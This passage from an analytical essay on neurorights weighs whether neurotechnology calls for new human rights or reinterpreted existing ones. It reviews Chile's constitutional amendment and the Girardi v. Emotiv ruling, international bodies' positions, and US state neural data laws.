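He also points out that every human right takes some decisions away from democratic majorities. A strict right over neural data might obstruct useful research, and strong mental privacy might deprive a court of evidence. He therefore puts the burden of persuasion on whoever proposes a new right.

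These are serious objections to Yuste's wording. Ienca and Andorno's list would probably do better. Their right to mental integrity has three stated conditions, so a court could at least apply it, and their right to psychological continuity covers harmless alterations that few existing rules address. But their right to mental privacy, like Yuste's, repeats existing rights.

### Is brain data special?

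Bublitz also objects to "neuroexceptionalism", the assumption that anything involving the brain must be different in kind. He asks what distinguishes neural data from search histories, bank records or phone location records. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives extra protection to health and genetic data, and these categories cover much neural data. He would add any neural data they don't cover to the list of specially protected data.

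The Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora (2026) expresses a similar doubt in a November opinion article, *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*. He asks why neural data cause such concern and whether they can be traced to an individual as DNA can.

Brain signals can identify people to some extent. Ienca and Andorno cite an experiment in which 45 volunteers read 75 acronyms, such as FBI and DVD, while researchers recorded their brain signals. A computer could then tell the volunteers apart with 94% accuracy. But picking one person out of 45 is much easier than out of millions, and the volunteers had all cooperated by reading the same list. DNA can be collected without a person's cooperation, for example from a used coffee cup.

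Neural data are currently less useful than DNA for identifying people. This does not defeat the case for protecting them, because a headset company usually already knows who its customers are. Yuste and Farahany worry more about what the company could learn about its customers from the data.

### Better readings instead of new rights

Alegre's objection is tactical: asking for new rights implies that the existing ones do not cover the problem. She told Spichak that this gives violators "a kind of a free pass". A government accused of invading someone's mental privacy could quote the campaigners in its defence. She does not see why anyone would call for new rights before testing the existing ones in court. The danger is greatest if the campaign fails, because governments could still quote the campaigners and victims would have no new right to rely on.

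Yuste's reply to critics is weak. He told Spichak that some of the criticism is "poorly informed", that existing rights and data privacy law do not cover neurorights adequately, and that some critics may receive industry funding. The experts Spichak interviewed said they had received none from neurotechnology companies, and a critic's funding does not affect whether Article 17 covers a brain scan. The treaty review is a much better answer, and it recommends starting with reinterpretation. In August 2026 Yuste still told La Prensa that a legal framework is indispensable, which critics who want ordinary legislation could accept.

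Several scholars have argued that reinterpreting existing rights would protect the mind. According to Istace, the legal scholar Sjors Ligthart and his colleagues proposed in 2022 that freedom of thought and the rights to privacy and mental integrity could together be adequate if courts and lawmakers developed them further. Nora Hertz also argued that year for interpreting existing rights, above all freedom of thought, in the light of current technology. This approach would produce derived rights, which are specific protections drawn from an older right. In 1991, for example, a UN committee derived the right to adequate housing from the right to an adequate standard of living. By contrast, the UN Human Rights Council recognised a healthy environment as a stand-alone right in 2021.

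Istace compares new rights with rights derived from existing ones by need and feasibility. On need, he finds that freedom of thought, privacy and integrity already offer a basis for protecting the mind, so new rights would require very strong justification. He grants that a new right has symbolic value and can rally support. He also notes that a committee can dilute an existing right by continually deriving claims from it, a problem that critics of rights inflation tend to overlook. He thinks the risk is small here, because control over one's own mind is close to the core of freedom of thought.

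A right derived from an existing one is easier to fit into the law because it has the same limits. For example, a protection against revealing mental states that was derived from privacy would be relative, meaning it could be restricted in some circumstances, as privacy can. Deriving a right also avoids negotiating a treaty, which could take years and fail. Advocates of sexual and reproductive rights reasoned the same way when they presented these rights as part of existing rights to health and autonomy.

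A new treaty has the consent of the states that ratify it, whereas governments often complain that creative interpretation of existing treaties erodes their sovereignty. A new treaty can also set up its own enforcement mechanisms. Genser and colleagues overstate the force of general comments when they call them binding on all parties to a treaty. Istace notes that some lawyers think these comments have no legal effect at all. Istace still prefers deriving neurorights from existing rights, ideally with a non-binding declaration to guide courts and legislators.

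His conclusion is reasonable, but his comparison favours it. He criticises new rights as vague in their current drafts, while judging existing rights by how precise they could become after scholars and courts elaborate them. Both kinds of right would need that work, and he admits that existing rights need a good deal of it.

### A device that changes what someone wants

Suppose a company sells a headband that stimulates the brain to help people sleep and, at the government's request, also makes them gradually fonder of the ruling party. The wearers feel no pain, receive no threats, and never find out. No such product is known to exist, but Ienca and Andorno proposed a right to psychological continuity with this sort of misuse in mind.

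Article 18(2) of the ICCPR seems the most obvious protection, since it bans coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt "a religion or belief of his choice", but Andorno sees two obstacles to applying it here. First, it covers religion and belief but not preferences in general, and liking a political party may be only a preference. Second, the Human Rights Committee's 1993 general comment associates coercion with threats of physical force or penal sanctions, and this government has threatened nobody. Andorno takes the comment to mean that only such threats count, so he doubts that Article 18(2) covers covert manipulation. The committee could treat threats as examples of coercion rather than its definition, but the government's lawyers would surely argue for Andorno's reading.

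A broader reading would start from Article 18(1), which protects freedom of thought itself and does not require coercion. Andorno objects that the classic human rights texts refer only to the freedom to manifest one's thoughts. But the passage he quotes from the Universal Declaration states that freedom of thought "includes" the freedom to manifest a religion or belief, which suggests that the right covers more than that. Article 18 uses almost identical terms.

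Istace, drawing on Shaheed's 2021 report to the UN, finds that freedom of thought includes a right not to reveal one's thoughts against one's will and a right not to have them "unduly altered". On this reading, the government violated the wearers' freedom of thought even though nobody threatened them, because it changed their political sympathies directly, hid this from them and gave them no chance to resist.

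The word "unduly" is hard to apply because ordinary persuasion also changes what people think. Farahany keeps this right narrow for that reason, and Bublitz and Istace both admit that the law has no settled account of when influence becomes manipulation. Because freedom of thought is absolute, the broader reading would also rule out compulsory brain treatment for violent offenders, a possibility Ienca and Andorno left open. To allow the treatment, a court would have to find that the alteration was not undue, and would then be weighing interests under a right that is supposed to exclude such weighing.

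Mental integrity would probably not help the wearers of the headband, because they are content. In the cases Andorno reviews, the European Court of Human Rights used the idea for people who had suffered, such as a suspect whom police forced to take a drug that made him vomit up a bag of narcotics.

The main advantage of a right to psychological continuity is that it would explicitly cover the headband. A court would still have to distinguish the device from a persuasive advertisement, so the new right does not avoid the problem of defining manipulation. Alegre's advice to test existing rights in court first has a weakness here, because people who do not know that their preferences have changed will not sue. A rule requiring inspectors to check what such devices do before they go on sale would protect wearers better than any right they had to enforce themselves.

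### How the positions have moved

Ienca and Andorno never insisted on new rights as firmly as the title of their paper, *Towards new human rights*, suggests. In 2017 they wrote that neurotechnology would require "a reconceptualization" of some rights "or even the creation of new rights". By 2021 Ienca was calling the choice between new rights and evolving interpretations the most pressing open question. To help answer it, he invoked Occam's razor, the principle of not multiplying entities unnecessarily, which Bublitz used against Yuste in 2022. In 2025 Ienca told Spichak that he was agnostic on the question.

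Bublitz objects largely to rights specific to the brain, not to all new rights. Istace reports that in 2020 he suggested a right to mental self-determination, which might protect people against drugs, advertising and nudging as well as neurotechnology.

Some scholars still argue, without these qualifications, that existing rights leave a gap. López Valle (2026) concludes in *Neurodireitos, agência humana e direito fundamental na Constituição brasileira* that Brazil's constitutional protections of expression, conscience and privacy are insufficient and that neurorights must become a new fundamental right. Danielle Zaror Miralles, a law professor at the University of Chile, takes the opposite view of Latin America. She told Spichak that most of the region's constitutions recognise privacy and that almost all its countries have data protection laws inspired by the GDPR.

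In his 2024 report for the Council of Europe, Andorno calls the choice between new and reinterpreted rights mainly theoretical. He cares more about how the law will protect people in practice and balance their rights against other interests. Yet he recommends recognising a right to mental privacy, even if it turns out to be only a more specific form of the general right to privacy. He thinks this would make clear that the law is protecting the self and not just another category of data. He does not want to leave the matter to judges, because court decisions can take years, usually settle only individual cases and may vary from court to court. As a first step he proposes a non-binding recommendation to European governments, with a binding protocol possible later.

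For mental privacy, Andorno is probably right that the choice is mainly theoretical, because a court could reach much the same result by applying the existing right to privacy to a brain scan. For covert changes of preference, the choice may have practical consequences, for a reason his own report explains. The European Court of Human Rights treats its convention as a "living instrument", to be interpreted in the light of present-day conditions, but it has held that it cannot derive "a right that was not included therein at the outset". A judge who doubted that freedom of thought had ever covered preferences could rely on that limit to reject the headband wearers' claim. If states had adopted psychological continuity as a new right in a binding protocol, the judge could not reject the claim on that ground.

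## What have courts, legislatures and international bodies chosen?

### Chile's constitutional amendment

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity by name in its constitution. According to the legislative record, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), Senator Guido Girardi and four colleagues proposed the amendment in October 2020, in a motion that credited Yuste and listed his five rights. Yuste also attended the Senate committee that examined the proposal.

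The senators' first draft would have created a new right. It linked physical and mental integrity to a person's identity and freedom, and it forbade anyone to "increase, decrease or disturb" that integrity by technological means without consent. A violation did not require harm, so the draft would probably have covered the headband that makes its wearers fonder of the ruling party. In that respect, it was at least as close to Ienca and Andorno's psychological continuity as to anything on Yuste's list.

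Congress adopted a weaker text, which says that science and technology must serve people and respect life and physical and mental integrity. It requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect especially "brain activity, as well as the information derived from it". Congress dropped the references to identity and freedom, along with the ban on interference without consent. Neither the proposed nor the final text included fair access or algorithmic bias, which the motion discussed at length.

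Lawyers disagree about whether Chile's amendment creates a right. *En defensa de los neuroderechos* (Sánchez, Colombara and Monti, 2024) collects comments from forty experts on the amendment's first court case. One of the critics among them, the law professor Pablo Contreras, argues that the amendment sets a goal for science and gives the legislature a task, but creates no "neuroright". Carlos Amunátegui Perelló, a law professor who defends the amendment, thinks that the words "brain activity" protect cognitive liberty and that the rest protects the privacy of neural data. In *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* (2025), he adds that Chile had merged most of Ienca and Andorno's rights into cognitive liberty before Farahany did.

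Chile's constitutional amendment extends an existing right to integrity and requires special protection for brain data. That protection is closest to Yuste's mental privacy. The amendment also requires legislators to set conditions and restrictions on the use of neurotechnology, whereas Farahany's cognitive liberty includes a freedom to use it.

### Girardi against Emotiv

Girardi tested the amendment himself. He bought an Insight, an EEG headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv, and received it in March 2022. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his own recordings, and Emotiv stored them in its cloud. José M. Muñoz, who contributed a brief on Girardi's side, writes in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) that the privacy policy also let the company share the data with third parties for purposes Girardi had never specifically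 approved.

Emotiv answered that Girardi had agreed to its terms, that the risks he named were hypothetical, and that he had never asked it to delete anything. It also said the data it kept for research were anonymous and therefore outside Chile's data protection law.

The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) ruled against the company on 9 August, reversing the Santiago Court of Appeals. It found that the company had violated two parts of Article 19 of the constitution: number 1, which covers physical and mental integrity and contains the 2021 amendment, and number 4, which covers privacy. It called the amendment a direct mandate of protection, so it did not think the amendment needed legislation to take effect.

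Most of the detailed reasoning, however, depends on an ordinary statute, Law 20.120, whose Article 11 requires prior, express, free and informed consent for scientific research on a human being. Because Emotiv kept customers' data for research, the court held that it needed specific consent stating the purpose of that research. Customers' acceptance of the terms of sale was not enough, and anonymising the data did not remove the need to obtain consent first.

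The court also cited UNESCO declarations on science and bioethics, and Article 15 of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which concerns the benefits of scientific progress. It did not mention the ICCPR's articles on privacy and freedom of thought. The judges mentioned Chile's data protection statute only when summarising each side's arguments.

Girardi wanted the court to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy and to halt sales in Chile until it did, but the judges ordered neither. They told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset, which lacked a customs certificate, and ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the device. They relied on existing rights, one of them recently amended, and on a rule about research. The result resembles the broader version of Yuste's mental privacy, because the judges protected the recordings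 without asking whether anyone had decoded them.

### Would data protection law have been enough?

Contreras thinks the amendment was not decisive in the case. In his view, the court never showed how Emotiv had damaged Girardi's integrity or privacy, and he doubts that processing anonymised recordings counts as research "on a human being". He would have based the deletion on the right to data protection. Chile's constitution already contained that right, as the senators acknowledged in their motion, and Girardi had invoked the rule on deletion in the data protection statute.

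Danielle Zaror Miralles, the University of Chile law professor, agrees that the amendment was irrelevant to the case. She told Spichak that it reflects a "colonial" idea that Chile previously had no legal protection for brain data, and that the hypothesis behind it is a "science fiction fantasy idea". Eduardo Bertoni, a human rights lawyer who contributed to the same collection as Contreras, argues that if the international instruments the court cited already protect people, it makes no more sense to talk of neurorights than of "cardiorights" or "hepatorights".

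Amunátegui replies that the judges connected the amendment to the research statute, and he expects the ruling to become a model for a right to mental privacy. Yuste told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the ruling was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence". In his contribution to the collection, he writes that Emotiv violated the amendment by accessing Girardi's brain data without permission. He also writes that the court relied on earlier case law about sensitive biometric data, but the judgment doesn't cite any earlier cases.

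Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* offers a better defence of the amendment. Even if data protection law could have justified the deletion, the amendment gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status.

Contreras seems to be right about this case. If Emotiv could identify Girardi's recordings to delete them, they were still personal data and the ordinary right to deletion applied. If some copies were anonymous, Emotiv could not have found his among them, whatever the constitution required. The amendment could matter more in later cases, because it requires Congress to give brain data extra protection.

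### Chile since the ruling

The court had said that a competent authority should examine devices like the Insight before they go on sale. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary powers. Contreras had objected to the ruling on the same ground, arguing that the judges were asking the authority to use a power that no statute gave it.

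The ruling also does not settle how the law treats inferences drawn from brain signals. The Insight turns these signals into performance scores and detects facial expressions. The scores are arguably "information derived from" brain activity, but the court dealt only with stored data. Even read broadly, the amendment would probably not cover the employer's eye-tracking camera, because its attention scores do not come from brain recordings.

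A companion bill would go much further than the amendment. It would establish rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy, according to Radu (2025) in *Cognitive frontiers*. Yuste says it would treat all neurotechnology, including consumer products, as medical devices, and neural data as medical data. That would give the health authority the power it lacked in 2024. The Senate approved the bill unanimously, but in April 2026 a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it, and Yuste was scheduled to speak.

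Few legislatures have got as far as Chile's. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has added mental integrity to its constitution as a principle. Mental integrity extends an existing idea and is closer to Ienca and Andorno's wording than to Yuste's. Members of Brazil's and Mexico's national legislatures proposed constitutional amendments in 2023.

### International bodies

The international text closest to Yuste's list is a set of ten non-binding principles on neurotechnology and human rights, which the legal committee of the Organization of American States adopted in March 2023. A group of experts that included Yuste advised the committee. The principles cover identity, autonomy and the privacy of neural activity, and call for non-discrimination and equal access to neurotechnology. In April 2023 the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, a regional assembly of legislators, issued a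 model law on neurorights.

UN officials have leaned towards applying existing rights. In 2022 the Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study neurotechnology, and the committee reported in 2024. A few months later, Liz Throssell, a spokesperson for the UN Human Rights Office, told Spichak that the existing framework addresses privacy and autonomy. She did not rule out gaps, but said that adding or amending rights takes a long time and that the important work now is to apply existing standards.

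The Secretary-General's report A/81/351, presented to the General Assembly in October 2026, covers neurotechnology in justice systems. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), its main warning is that governments could obtain recordings from a gaming or wellness headset and use them as evidence in court. The report treats this as a threat to existing rights, including privacy, freedom of thought and a fair trial. It calls for prohibitions on coercive and abusive uses, and for scientific validation, informed consent and independent oversight.

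A ban on coercive uses would cover the painless police headset that worried Genser and colleagues. The demand for validation is just as important, because a court relying on a method with the 70% accuracy of the early experiment on adding and subtracting would get three intentions in ten wrong.

The Secretary-General follows Yuste more closely on data than on new rights. He calls neural data "uniquely sensitive personal data" and defines them as data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. This definition includes anatomical brain scans but excludes heart-rate readings and videos of people's eyes.

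In November 2025 UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. Its stated aim is to turn values and principles into policy recommendations and plans for carrying them out. It gives nobody a right to enforce in court, and a month later Radu wrote that there was still no binding international framework on neurotechnology. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had separately concluded that states should adapt existing human rights law rather than create new rights. This conclusion is close to Istace's position and favors neither Farahany's single right nor Yuste's five.

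Radu reports that the Council of Europe independently reached the same conclusion about adapting existing law.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, doubts that protecting individuals' data is enough. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, concerns systems that combine neurotechnology with artificial intelligence. Such a system could infer a person's mental state, adjust what it presents to them, measure the reaction and adjust again. The group wants governments to regulate the whole infrastructure behind these systems, including devices, models, cloud services and business practices.

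The statement proposes no new right. Its focus on continuous influence is closest to Farahany's position, since she also objects to technologies that shape behaviour even when nobody steals a brain recording. It says that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it calls for regulation proportionate to both present and plausible future risks.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has treated the subject mainly as a matter of innovation and data policy. Its 2019 recommendation, which 39 countries have accepted, includes safeguarding personal brain data among nine principles for responsible innovation. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the OECD followed this in October 2026 with a paper on governing neural data. Officials from national data protection authorities helped write the paper.

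### Neural data law in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which can include how they collect, use or share neural data. But it must apply those tests case by case and cannot regulate medical devices, as Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026). The FTC could easily pursue a company that promised not to sell brain recordings and then sold them. It would have a harder case if the company's user agreement openly allowed the sale, as most of the agreements in the Neurorights Foundation's survey do.

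States have therefore acted first. The foundation worked with the Colorado Medical Society on the bill that became Colorado's 2024 law. The law creates no human right, but it puts part of Yuste's mental privacy into practice by extending the state's privacy act to data from the analysis of a person's "biological, genetic, biochemical, physiological, or neural properties". However, it covers non-neural data only if the data are used to identify someone, a condition that Magee, Ienca and Farahany criticised. This excludes an employer who uses eye tracking to infer a worker's attention and already knows who the worker is.

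Radu repeats their finding that most mental privacy laws cover only data taken directly from the nervous system. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act instead requires private companies to tell people what biometric data they collect and how they store and use it. Farahany told Spichak that the act was a good start, but she would also keep data that reveals mental states on the device that collects it.

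Definitions of neural data also vary from state to state, which makes it harder for neuroscientists to collect and share recordings. Muñoz argues in The Transmitter that laws should regulate neural data by use rather than source. The Emotiv judgment gives his argument some support, because the court objected to Emotiv using a customer's data for research he had not specifically approved. A rule about use could also treat headsets and cameras alike when employers use them to score attention, as Farahany wants.

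However, rules about use let a company store raw recordings for a permitted purpose, and when better decoders arrive, the company may be able to learn things from them that nobody foresaw when the customer agreed. Farahany's proposal to keep the data on the device would prevent this, but researchers who need to share recordings with other laboratories could not work that way. Consumer companies and research institutions probably need different rules on storage, even if the same rules on use apply to both.

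### Which of Yuste's five rights have become law?

None of the five has become a stand-alone right in Chile, Rio Grande do Sul or Colorado. Two have become law in part.

| Yuste's right | Enacted in these three places | Proposed or non-binding |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Partly, as protection of neural data in Chile and Colorado | Chile's bill; the inter-American principles |
| Identity | Partly, as mental integrity in Chile and Rio Grande do Sul | Chile's bill; the inter-American principles |
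| Agency or free will | No | Chile's bill; the inter-American principle of autonomy |
| Fair access to augmentation | No | The inter-American principle of equal access |
| Protection from algorithmic bias | No, not as a right about neurotechnology | The inter-American principle of non-discrimination |

Mental privacy has advanced furthest in law, probably because legislators can add neural data to a privacy statute without deciding what a self is or whether the will is free. The Chilean senators expected ordinary data law to help with bias too, and their motion cited a separate data protection bill that would let people object to automated assessments of them.

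A right to fair access may already exist in a weak form, since Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The Chilean judges cited that article in a ruling that restrained a company selling headsets, but no one in the case had asked the court to provide one.
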